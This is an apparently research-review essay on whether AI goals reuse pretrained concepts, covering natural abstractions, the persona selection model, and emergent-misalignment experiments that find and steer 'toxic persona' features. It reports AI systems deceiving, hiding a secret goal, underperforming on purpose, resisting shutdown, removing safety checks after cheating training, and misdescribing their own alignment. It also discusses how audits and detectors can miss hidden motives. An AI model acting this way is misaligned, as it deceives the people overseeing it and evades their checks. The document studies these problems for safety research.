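A language model learns concepts such as helpfulness and honesty in pretraining, before post-training gives it any lasting aim. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that learning these concepts early makes them more likely to structure the model's later motives. Natural selection could not have built human motives around the concept of genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. But Carlsmith also warns that a system can know what a concept means without being motivated by it. A liar, for example, can use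 a good understanding of honesty to deceive people.

If a goal is a pointer to a pretrained concept, understanding the goal involves finding out which concept it points to and what that concept covers. Researchers can start studying the concept in the base model, before the goal exists.

### Natural abstractions

A pointer is readable only if it points to a concept that people share. The best-known reason to expect learning systems to share our concepts is the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims: for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything about the system that matters far away from it; these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought; and many different kinds of learning system arrive at roughly the same summaries.

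*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) explains the idea with trees. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no predictable difference to anything at a distance, because noise swamps their effects. The information left after discarding such details is roughly what people mean by "tree". A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees, but nothing in it would correspond simply to the concept of a tree. Real networks can't track every molecule, so they must use a summary like the human concept. Researchers have found networks in which a single neuron or a simple direction responds to trees.

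Human values are a harder case, because they are a property of people, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would contain a simple representation of human values and, if they did, only a 10–20% chance that further training would make a network pursue those values. That left the whole approach with about a 10% chance of working in the short term. These numbers are guesses, but Wentworth evidently expected it to be harder to turn the concept into a goal than to get a network to learn it.

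However, any training signal is only a proxy for what people want. Suppose human raters score answers for helpfulness and sometimes make mistakes. If the mistakes are irregular, the network can hardly do better than predict the scores with its own concept of helpfulness. If the raters regularly overrate confident answers, a network with enough data will do better by modelling the raters. So the data must be good enough to pick out the human concept but too noisy to reveal the raters' habits, and Wentworth thought it might be impossible to meet both conditions. Researchers also couldn't be sure afterwards that the training had worked. They might overlook even a simple representation of human values, because they don't know what kind of object to look for.

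Experiments since 2020 support this argument for individual traits. For example, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found directions for evil and sycophancy early in pretraining. Such traits are much easier targets than human values as a whole, but they may be enough to make a model's goals understandable. An auditor checking whether a model is deceitful needs a representation of deceit but not a complete theory of what people value.

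### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, concerns characters rather than values in general. It holds that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes the Assistant as a character in a story that the AI generates. According to the summary, the AI is purely playing a role before post-training, and this basic picture stays the same afterwards.

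The network is therefore something like an author. Marks and colleagues question attributing beliefs and goals to the network, but think it is reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel. They don't claim the Assistant explains everything a system does, and they leave open whether the network could have aims of its own.

The model can explain some otherwise puzzling behaviour. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse at those moments. Training for good play is unlikely to encourage this, but a character based on people might well panic. These examples show human-like talk and habits, though, so they are only weak evidence about goals.

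Marks and colleagues think this is a reason for optimism about audits, in which researchers examine a model for dangerous motives before releasing it. If the Assistant's motives come from characters in human text, auditors can start with familiar ones such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, instead of having to search for any possible alien drive. The network should also represent deceit by the Assistant much as it represents deceit by people in its pretraining text, which gives researchers plenty of examples for building a detector. The traits that shape the Assistant's behaviour may also be active inside the network while it runs, in which case a detector could pick them up. Anthropic already uses detectors for selected traits, including deception and awareness of being tested, to monitor its models before release.

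Each step depends on the others. If a model represented its own deceit in a new way, a detector trained on stories about liars would miss it, even if the motive were ordinary. The detector would also fail if the motive became active only after the audit.

### Familiar motives can be dangerous

The motives in human text include terrible ones, such as megalomania and resentment, and they aren't limited to human characters. Marks and colleagues report that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and for computer-controlled characters in video games, are commonly active in conversations with the Assistant. Post-training teaches the model that the Assistant is an AI, and many of the best-known AIs in fiction are villains.

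Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and they wrote the start of its private reasoning, in which it was to be careful not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", reasoned that nobody could detect this goal unless it raised the subject, and gave the user a friendly answer that didn't mention it. An AI that pursues paperclips at humanity's expense is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, and they conclude that the network produced a secret that an AI character might plausibly have.

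The researchers had written that Claude Opus 4 had a secret goal and left only the content blank, so the result shows what the network fills in when its context implies that the Assistant is hiding a goal. It isn't evidence that Claude Opus 4 was secretly pursuing paperclips. Marks and colleagues add that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips.

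Neither observation is evidence that these goals are hard to understand. Anyone who has read about AI takeover would recognise the paperclip schemer at once. But a goal can be human-like without being safe, and Carlsmith argues that AIs with strange motives could be safe if they reliably refused to seek power. The main advantage of human-like motives is predictability, and Carlsmith agrees that people will find it harder to predict how stranger motives apply in a new case.

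The known cases of AI misbehaviour so far fit the expectation of familiar motives fairly well. Carlsmith reviewed reports up to late 2025 of AI systems that deceived people, underperformed on purpose or resisted shutdown. Most seemed to pursue recognisable ends, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or finishing a task, and a few may have valued power or survival for its own sake. None looked like an especially worrying pursuit of an alien goal. Carlsmith cautioned that this could change fast, and found some models' written reasoning strange enough to suggest an alien mind. The evidence also includes only behaviour that people noticed and could interpret, so it may overrepresent familiar motives.

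Knowing that a model's motive will be familiar also narrows an auditor's search less than it seems to, because human text contains a huge variety of characters. Naming the motive isn't enough to predict what the model will do either, since an ambitious assistant might work hard for its users or try to replace them.

But developers can change which characters are available. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and others, who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. Marks and colleagues hope to use stories to introduce traits that are rare in human characters, such as being comfortable with modification or shutdown. Those traits would have few human precedents, but developers would at least have written the examples the model learned them from.

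### When a concept's label fits but its coverage differs

A concept that fits human text may still pick out different things in situations that no human text describes. Suppose an audit correctly finds that an assistant's goal is to help the user, and a user asks for help to stop gambling. A human friend could listen, give advice or look after the user's bank card. In stories about such friends, the person being helped usually gets what they asked for, benefits from it, feels grateful and stays in charge of their own life. These outcomes occur together partly because friends have limited powers. A friend would find it hard to win someone's lasting gratitude without doing any good, or to take over someone's life without anybody noticing.

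Now suppose the assistant controls the user's accounts, messages and calendar, and can predict what to say, and when, to change the user's mind. It could block payments, quietly cancel meetings with friends who gamble, and phrase every message so that the user agrees and feels grateful. The user would stop gambling, but the assistant would now make most of the decisions. A network whose concept of help depends mainly on results and gratitude would count this as help, while one that gives more weight to the user's control over their life would not. Both concepts could have predicted ordinary text about friends equally well, just as seeking doors and seeking red things earned the same reward in the maze.

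More power makes the problem worse. Write h(a) for how far people would, on reflection, count an action a as help, and c(a) for how far the network's concept does. Pretraining keeps c close to h for the kinds of action that people write about. An agent whose goal points to c then chooses

a* = the available action with the highest c(a)

A more powerful agent has more actions available, including many that no text describes. Choosing the action with the highest c also favours actions that c overrates. The two concepts might therefore match on almost every action and still differ on the one the agent takes. The auditor would then have detected the goal and named it correctly but would predict the agent's behaviour badly.

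In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, Bostock accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument, but argues that a model that becomes superintelligent will have to extrapolate from the characters it knows, because pretraining text contains no real examples of superintelligent AI. Bostock asks what a virtuous Claude would think about "plorking" humanity's "greenge", using invented words because a superintelligence would face choices that people have no concepts for yet. Bostock expects reinforcement learning to extend Claude's values differently from the way people would extend their own by learning and reflecting.

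In the comments, one reader replied that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no examples to follow either. That is a fair objection to comparing AI with an ideal path of human growth, but it doesn't solve the prediction problem. Another reader expected a model's motives to carry over as it became more capable, with no sudden switch when it reached superintelligence. This could well be true, but in the gambling example the assistant keeps the same motive, based on the same concept of help, and the trouble comes from the new actions available to it.

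The natural abstraction hypothesis is a better reply. If "help" is a summary that any good predictor of human affairs would arrive at, the network's version should resemble the human one even in new situations. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) describes what would follow if networks had no faithful equivalent of human concepts. They could not robustly follow instructions, and interpretability would provide only weak correlations that fail in new settings. An AI that valued humans would protect whatever its own concept of "human" covered, and might replace people with something that needs fewer resources. Wentworth thought the hypothesis would probably hold, and gave a 10–20% chance to the view, attributed to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that it fails where it matters.

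Yudkowsky's response was less sweeping than the view Wentworth had described. Yudkowsky expected AIs to share human concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons, but to diverge more on concepts about action, and most of all on concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. Yudkowsky put human values in this last group. A commenter objected that anything trying to predict people would need to represent what they value, whatever its own internals. That seems right, and language models do have to predict people who resent being managed. But even if the network contains a suitable concept, training could still build the goal from a nearby one, such as the user's approval.

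How much this objection matters depends on what the agent can do. Carlsmith compares an AI's motives to an image classifier that disagrees with people about some contrived pictures but works well enough in practice. On this view, the AI's concepts only have to give safe results in the situations it meets, and developers can limit those situations by restricting what it can do. The objection is therefore fairly weak for an assistant with roughly the powers of a human helper, but strong for an agent with far greater powers, because people can't test all its options in advance or rely on human text to cover them.

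### Interpretability may find mostly what is familiar

Most of the evidence that models reuse human concepts comes from tools that work best on human concepts. To build a detector for deceit, a researcher needs examples that people have labeled as deceitful. People also name a sparse autoencoder's features by reading the texts that activate them, so a feature that matches no human idea may go unnamed. Marks and colleagues concede that reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, the evidence makes their model look better than it should. They compare this to the streetlight effect, in which people search where it is easiest to look. Carlsmith likewise warns of "serious selection effects" in findings that networks contain human-like representations.

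A made-up example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose that a share r of the representations behind a model's goals comes from pretraining, and that researchers find each of these with probability p. They find each new representation with a lower probability q. The share of reused representations among those they find will be

rp / (rp + (1 − r)q)

If half the representations are reused, and researchers find 60% of the reused ones but only 10% of the new ones, about 86% of the representations they find will be reused. They would conclude that new representations are rare, even though half of the total are new. Nobody has measured these detection rates for goals, so we don't know whether the true bias is close to this large.

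One way around the problem is to measure how much of a behaviour the known representations fail to explain. As the previous section described, the features that Galichin and colleagues selected accounted for only part of the refusal direction, and removing the persona subspace from Nadaf's finished model left most of the misalignment in place. The remainder could be reused structure that the methods missed, so these results don't show that the models built something new, though they may well have.

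Reuse also makes detection harder. If a network represents deceit in the same way for every character, that representation may be active because the user is lying, because the Assistant is summarising a spy novel, or because the Assistant is lying. A useful detector has to identify which character the deceit belongs to.

The relevant trait may also be inactive during the audit. Marks and colleagues support their expectation with studies of emergently misaligned models, in which representations of bad personas were active. Those models misbehaved openly, although only some of the time. A commenter on Bostock's essay describes a more worrying character, one that represses its rebellious impulses until it believes it is powerful enough not to care what people think. The network might represent those impulses even while the character suppresses them, as a person can be angry without saying so.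 Or it might represent them only once the opportunity arises, and then an audit in ordinary conditions would miss them.

### What would refute the argument

Wentworth considers it an empirical question whether the world allows short summaries and whether people think in them. The claim that different learning systems converge on the same summaries is more mathematical, but experiments have to show whether any theorem applies to real networks. Bostock doubts that such results would cover a superintelligence, because it would predict the world much better than people do. If equally capable language models trained on similar text consistently drew the boundaries of concepts such as consent or help in different places, that would be evidence against convergence.

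The expectation that a model's motives will be familiar would fail if a model persistently pursued a goal that no character in human text would have. Marks and colleagues make such a failure harder to establish by explaining some strange behaviour as poor execution. When a model claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they suggest, it resembles an author who makes a character say something false because the author doesn't know better. This explanation is reasonable for arithmetic, but it could be applied to almost any strange behaviour. One way to keep the claim testable is to look for consistency, since simple errors should become rarer as models improve and shouldn't keep serving the same goal across unrelated tasks.

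The most promising place to look for goals that don't come from a character is training that has little to do with human conversation. Marks and colleagues name work with industrial sensors, genomic data and the direct control of equipment in hundreds of factories. They expect that much more post-training would create more opportunities for such goals to form. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression, which was not based on measurement, was that the persona model had not become a worse guide.

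Researchers could test whether the Assistant reuses the pretrained concept of deceit by building one detector from pretraining text and another from known cases of deceit by the Assistant. If only the second worked on new cases of the Assistant's deceit, that deceit would have its own representation, and the large supply of human text would help auditors little.

Experiments can test only part of the claim about what concepts cover. Researchers can invent unfamiliar cases that people can still judge and check whether the model's concept agrees with those judgments. They can't do this for choices people don't understand, and there may be no correct answer to compare with when thoughtful people disagree about what counts as help.

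The easiest part to test is whether goals are active and detectable while a model runs, because researchers can train a known goal into a model and ask auditors who don't know it to find it. If researchers trained in some goals by reusing a pretrained character and others without one, the auditors' success rates would also estimate p and q. If the legibility claim is right, auditors should find the goals built from characters more often, and equal success on both kinds would be strong evidence against it.

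## What researchers can read from a reused concept, and where reading fails

Emergent misalignment is a good first test of the legibility claim, but an easy one, because researchers have the same network before and after the bad fine-tuning and already know how the fine-tuned version misbehaves. An auditor looking for a hidden motive doesn't know how the model misbehaves, so failing this test would be stronger evidence against the claim than passing it would be in favor.

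### Finding what changed in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in one field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The models also gave malicious answers on other subjects. For instance, when a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

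To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. It was trained on activations from GPT-4o's base model as that model processed pretraining text, so its features describe directions the network already used before post-training. These results are therefore more firmly linked to pretraining than Nadaf's reckless-speaker subspace is.

The researchers ran GPT-4o and each fine-tuned model on 44 open-ended questions and ranked features by how much their average activity had risen after fine-tuning. A rise in activity doesn't show that a feature causes misalignment, so they tested the top 1,000 by adding each one's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations. For the most promising features, they adjusted the strength of this addition so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and they kept the ten that caused the most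 misalignment. Subtracting these features' directions from the misaligned models' activations made the models behave better.

The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues called "toxic persona", had the tenth-largest rise out of 2.1 million. That rise separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every well-behaved one, and a single question was enough to measure it. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, reports that subtracting the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but reduced it less in the one trained on bad legal advice.

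The search partly worked even without the 44 questions. When the researchers measured activity only on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still among the top 100. But they needed the questions, and a way to grade the answers, to find out which of those 100 features caused the misbehaviour.

Ranking features by how much they changed can also miss important causes, as Vetter and colleagues found in other models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried a more direct measure. Write a for the activations at one token, ā for their average over many prompts, d for a feature's direction, and g for the gradient of the loss on a particular answer, where a lower loss means a more probable answer. Then

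attribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The result is large when a feature is unusually active and its activity makes that answer more likely. The researchers calculated this for misaligned answers and subtracted the value for acceptable answers to the same prompts. The 100 features with the largest difference included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activity had changed most. The method also needs only one model, so it is more useful to an auditor who has no clean copy for comparison.

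### The assistant feature that weakened

Bad training weakens some features and strengthens others. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a search through the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. Most of the ten that best repaired the misaligned models were associated with giving advice or answering questions. The one whose activity fell most, which the researchers called the "assistant persona" feature, is active on instructional web pages and, in chats, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

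Amplifying this feature in the misaligned models brought their misalignment scores below 1%, and fewer than 1% of their answers were incoherent. Every other feature that repaired the models made them less coherent. Many features that could repair a misaligned model did little harm when the researchers subtracted them from the original GPT-4o, but the misaligned persona features could be used either to misalign models or to repair them. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned features drive the bad behaviour and the assistant features protect against it.

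A researcher who looked only for a villain concept would miss half of the change. The repair's success is weaker evidence about what went wrong, because strongly amplifying an assistant feature might override many different faults.

### From a feature to a name

Wang and colleagues named each feature by looking at the passages that activated it most in open collections of web text and chats. The toxic persona feature responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include wartime German airmen laughing about shooting at buildings and a man boasting about his system for seducing women. In chats, the feature was most active when users asked the model to play a character without ethics. Steering with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. The name fits the web text, the chats and the effect of steering, so it has better support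 than most feature labels.

Most of the rest of the ten concern sarcasm or fiction, including satirical bad advice, sarcastic quotes from fictional characters and scathing reviews, which complicates the diagnosis. A satirist and a criminal might both recommend robbing a bank, but only the criminal would be likely to help with the robbery. The models' answers to questions don't distinguish these two characters well, and an auditor would want to know which one a model was acting as before it got access to a bank account.

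Dupre la Tour and Mossing found another feature that is hard to name by its effects. They studied one model with broad misalignment and another that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature had the highest attribution in both cases. Amplifying it in well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Someone who had studied only one of the two original models might have called the feature "evil" or "sycophantic", depending on which model it was. The feature is most active in web text on heated political argument, and the researchers settled on the name "provocative".

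Persona vectors start with a named trait instead. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe how it works. A researcher writes a description of the trait, an instruction that should bring it out and another that should suppress it. The model answers the same questions under both instructions. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that fail on either score. As with other concept directions, the persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the remaining answers in each group.

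A vector built from a named concept may not cover everything people mean by the name. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the texts behind their "evil" vectors using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, in response to wounded pride, for an ideal, and for pleasure. Wounded pride and idealism were rare throughout pretraining, partly because of the researchers' prompts. A vector built from these texts might be poor at detecting an assistant that hurts people because it thinks it is doing right.

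Persona vectors also break down into finer parts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared three of them with a crosscoder's features, and the highest cosine similarity between any vector and any feature was only 0.38. The evil vector matched features for violence, manipulation and attempts to subvert a model through its prompt. A feature for elaborate dramatic prose was among the ten best matches for both the evil and hallucination vectors, so these vectors may partly measure theatrical writing. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a similar structure in characters that a model plays on request. At the earliest layer examined, four characters shared 34 of the selected features, and the Assistant had 24 of those. The characters differed mainly in features for tone and subject matter.

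Sometimes a researcher can't compute a vector. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two open models. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write evil examples, so there was nothing to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned variant brought out the trait in the original model, so the first attempt failed because the model refused, not because it lacked the concept.

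The method also revealed little about the traits closest to goals. Both models already scored so high on all nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being goal-oriented or autonomous, that steering added little. Zeng and colleagues tested these traits by asking each model how it would handle a task, without giving it one to carry out, and gpt-oss-20b judged both its own answers and the other model's. High scores on such a test are weak evidence that a model pursues goals.

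### What a name predicts

Feature names have some predictive value in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in the feature for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and gave more satirical or absurd answers, as the name would suggest. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. But each fine-tuned model had its own pattern of misbehaviour, which didn't match the effect of any single feature. A researcher would therefore need to know the mixture of features to predict what a model would do.

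A feature can correctly signal that something is wrong with a model even when its label misdescribes the problem. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained without cheating. On other tests, the model trained to cheat more often removed safety checks and more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. However, amplifying the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o did not make such answers more common, while amplifying a feature for one character deceiving another did.

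Researchers also hope to predict how a dataset will change a model before training on it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues note that persona vectors are already used to filter out unsafe training data. One way is to run the proposed answers through the model and measure how far their activations lie along the vector. A related experiment shows, however, that a good correlation between such a measurement and later behaviour can be misleading. Nadaf calculated how far the first training step on a dataset would shift the model towards misaligned answers on each of 75 groups of questions. These forecasts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the shifts that training later produced.

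Most of that success came from identifying questions whose answers were easy to shift whatever the training data. The forecast hardly distinguished harmful data from harmless data. Insecure code and the same code framed as educational material differed by only about 7% of the effect they shared, and a training step on ordinary friendly chat pushed towards misalignment slightly more directly than one on insecure code. After training, a judge found misaligned answers in 1.8–5.2% of cases for the insecure code and 4.5–8.0% for the educational version. The forecast was therefore a poor guide to whether a dataset is safe, since judging that requires comparing datasets.

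### How misaligned models describe themselves

If bad training gives the Assistant a bad character, the model might describe itself that way, and some models do. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this more systematically in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets and measured how often each model answered harmfully when asked 350 questions about subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice. They also showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

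| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Describes itself as |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | Misaligned, in 96–100% of trials |
| Insecure code | 65% | Aligned, in every trial |
| Bad security advice | 97% | Aligned, in every trial |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | Aligned, in every trial |

A second test gave the same split. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The model trained on risky financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The model trained on insecure code picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its own harmful ones only 14% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed a weaker version of the pattern.

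Weckauff and colleagues call the models that deny their misalignment "inverted" personas, and suggest that training strengthened these models' harmful traits but not the traits that govern self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular. This was also true of the models that admitted to being misaligned, so the result shows that a model's self-description can fail to match its behaviour, but not why this happened with only three datasets. Another possibility is that the models were lying, since a deceptive character would also claim to be aligned. These tests can't distinguish a deceptive character from one with a mistaken view of itself.

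An accurate self-description also doesn't show that a model can inspect its own workings, because a model playing a villain would call itself a villain no matter what it could detect inside itself. Either way, an auditor who relied on which of the two descriptions each model chose would have approved half of the models, including the one that gave harmful answers to the most questions.

### Is "it became a villain" an accurate name?

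All of this assumes a misaligned model still has definite characters to choose from. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart and keep each one consistent. They had models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flowers, and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. Each character rated every statement ten times.

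Let μ be a character's average rating of a statement over the ten repetitions, and σ the standard deviation of those ten ratings. The two metrics are

susceptibility = the standard deviation of μ across characters, averaged over statements

robustness = 1 / (the average of σ over all characters and statements)

Susceptibility is high when different characters give different answers, and robustness is high when the same character keeps giving the same answer. Costa and Vicente compared four models from the GPT and Qwen families before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on either insecure or secure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% on average and lowered robustness by 75%.

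Robustness fell sharply after fine-tuning on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. The remaining difference went in the same direction in all four models. Unstable answers also moved further after insecure code, often by two or more points on the scale, compared with usually one point after secure code.

The rise in susceptibility is odd evidence for a collapse, since it means the characters' average answers moved further apart. Costa and Vicente explain it by polarisation. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Characters who once differed by a point or two could now be at opposite ends of the scale. The ratings became less nuanced, but the model did not obviously lose the ability to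 tell characters apart. More direct evidence comes from the activations of Qwen3-235B as it prepared to play 1,000 characters. In the final layer, the differences between characters were spread over 10.5% fewer effective dimensions after insecure code than before fine-tuning, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Averaged over all layers, the gap between insecure and secure code was only half a percentage point, and each kind of fine-tuning was run only once.

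General damage to the models is at most a partial explanation. None of the four models did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table without error when instructed to. But the two Qwen models became much less coherent in open-ended answers after training on either secure or insecure code. With gentler training on bad medical, financial and sports advice, two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but susceptibility rose by only 4–16%.

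When the original models answered the questionnaire as an openly toxic character, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything, including those two. These answers don't suggest that the models simply took on a stock evil character, but the test isn't conclusive because a villain might lie on a questionnaire.

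"It became a villain" is therefore a reasonable description of part of the change. The feature that most strongly affects misalignment in GPT-4o is associated with the speech of bad people, and models trained on reckless financial advice behave and describe themselves much as a reckless character would. But the description leaves out the weakened assistant and the sarcastic voices, and it implies that the models are more consistent than they are. In Weckauff and colleagues' experiment, every model looked worse when judged by the most harmful of ten answers than by a single one. A better description is that the default character has weakened and the model now draws, unevenly, on several bad or unserious ones. This still describes the model in human terms, so it fits the legibility claim, but it allows much less precise predictions than "villain" seems to.

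### Locating a concept and controlling it

Removing a direction from a misaligned model may not eliminate the misalignment, even when adding that direction causes misalignment. In Nadaf's experiments, removing the reckless-speaker subspace throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely. Removing it from the activations of an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers reduced misalignment by only 36% (95% confidence interval 16.6% to 51.9%), while removing a random subspace had essentially no effect. The subspace therefore contributes to the finished model's misbehaviour, but the experiment doesn't show whether some misbehaviour remained because it has other causes within the model or because removal at that stage is a weaker operation.

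Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the concept out of the weights after training. In one, Nadaf tried to delete a standing tendency to behave badly while keeping the ability to portray a bad character on request. The edit reduced the ability at least as much as the tendency, though this was the least sensitive of the three tests.

Another experiment subtracted the persona's share of the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. That share was 0.3% of the total change, and deleting it did not reduce misalignment. This fits the earlier finding that preventing fine-tuning from changing weights along the persona directions made no difference.

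The most revealing edit stopped the matrices that write into the model's activations from writing along the persona directions. Nadaf then injected the persona into the edited model at increasing doses. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, though it should have taken a larger dose if the edit had removed the disposition. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear.

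These failures don't rule out a successful edit. All three edits used the same simple method to convert activation directions into weight directions, and the resulting weight directions had little to do with misalignment. Fine-tuning had concentrated its changes in a different set of weight directions, which Nadaf did not edit after training. Nadaf also measured the effects by the probabilities of prepared answers and did not have a judge grade new ones.

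Locating a concept means finding a direction that tracks it and has some causal effect, while controlling it means reliably changing the behaviour, including in new contexts, without damaging much else. Researchers have located misaligned personas much more convincingly than they have controlled them. Pushing a model away from a known direction during training can also backfire. In work that Nadaf reviews, Chen and colleagues penalised a trait's direction during fine-tuning, and the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller model away from the persona direction while it trained, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%.

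Researchers can also control a model's behavior without a full diagnosis, as the assistant feature shows, but doing so may have side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested a method that adds a trait's vector during fine-tuning to reduce how much training itself strengthens the trait. The method kept answers coherent but only partly suppressed the traits. The study also found signs that persona vectors overlap with the mechanisms for refusing harmful requests. This overlap mostly made the models safer, but it did not do so with the sycophancy vector in a Llama model. A researcher who checked only for sycophancy would have missed that effect on safety.

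## Why reusing a whole concept changes behaviour broadly

The claim that behaviour changes abruptly is about both speed and breadth, which need separate explanations. A model could become malicious on every subject over a long training run, or pick up one narrow bad habit within a few steps. Most of the evidence about breadth comes from research on emergent misalignment, and any explanation has to account for the result of a control in the first experiment.

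### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with programming and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the assistant didn't mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recall in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

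According to figures Nadaf cites, it did so 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, such as how to make a quick buck, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the behaviour spreads, because the researchers had not used those questions while developing the datasets.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model, one on secure code written for the same requests and one on the same insecure code with the requests changed. In the changed requests, users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second, "educational" control is more informative because the assistant's answers were identical to those in the harmful dataset and only the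 requests differed.

The paper later appeared in Nature, and its *Peer Review File* discusses several simpler explanations. A referee wondered whether words like "exploit" in the code had caused the effect, but the researchers had filtered out such words, and the educational dataset contained the same code anyway. Safety training wasn't the cause either, since base models also became misaligned. The models hadn't simply lost the ability to refuse, because models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests behaved very differently from the insecure-code models.

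In the same exchange, Betley and colleagues declined to say that their models had misaligned goals. The bad behaviour didn't seem to aim at anything. For instance, changing a test's wording from "you get points" to "you lose points" made no important difference. The experiment is therefore evidence about traits rather than goals.

Harmless data can have equally broad effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names makes it answer as if it were the 19th century. Marks and colleagues mention that such a model gives the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. An explanation that applies only to harmful data would therefore be too narrow.

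### What an answer implies about the speaker

The persona selection model explains both results in the same way. An answer is evidence about the sort of character who would give it, and training on the answer makes the Assistant more like that character. One can write this as a form of Bayes' rule:

P(character | data) ∝ P(character) × P(answer₁ | prompt₁, character) × P(answer₂ | prompt₂, character) × …

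The first term on the right is the prior, which is how plausible the character was before the new training. Each of the other terms is the probability that this character would give a particular answer to a particular prompt. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled so that all the characters' probabilities add up to one.

An example with two characters shows why evidence from one domain affects the others. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being a careful helper and 1% to its being a saboteur. It then trains on two bad answers to coding questions.

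| Domain | Chance that the careful helper answers badly | Chance that the saboteur answers badly | Expected bad answers before training | Expected bad answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1% | 50% | 1.5% | 48% |
| Medicine | 1% | 40% | 1.4% | 39% |
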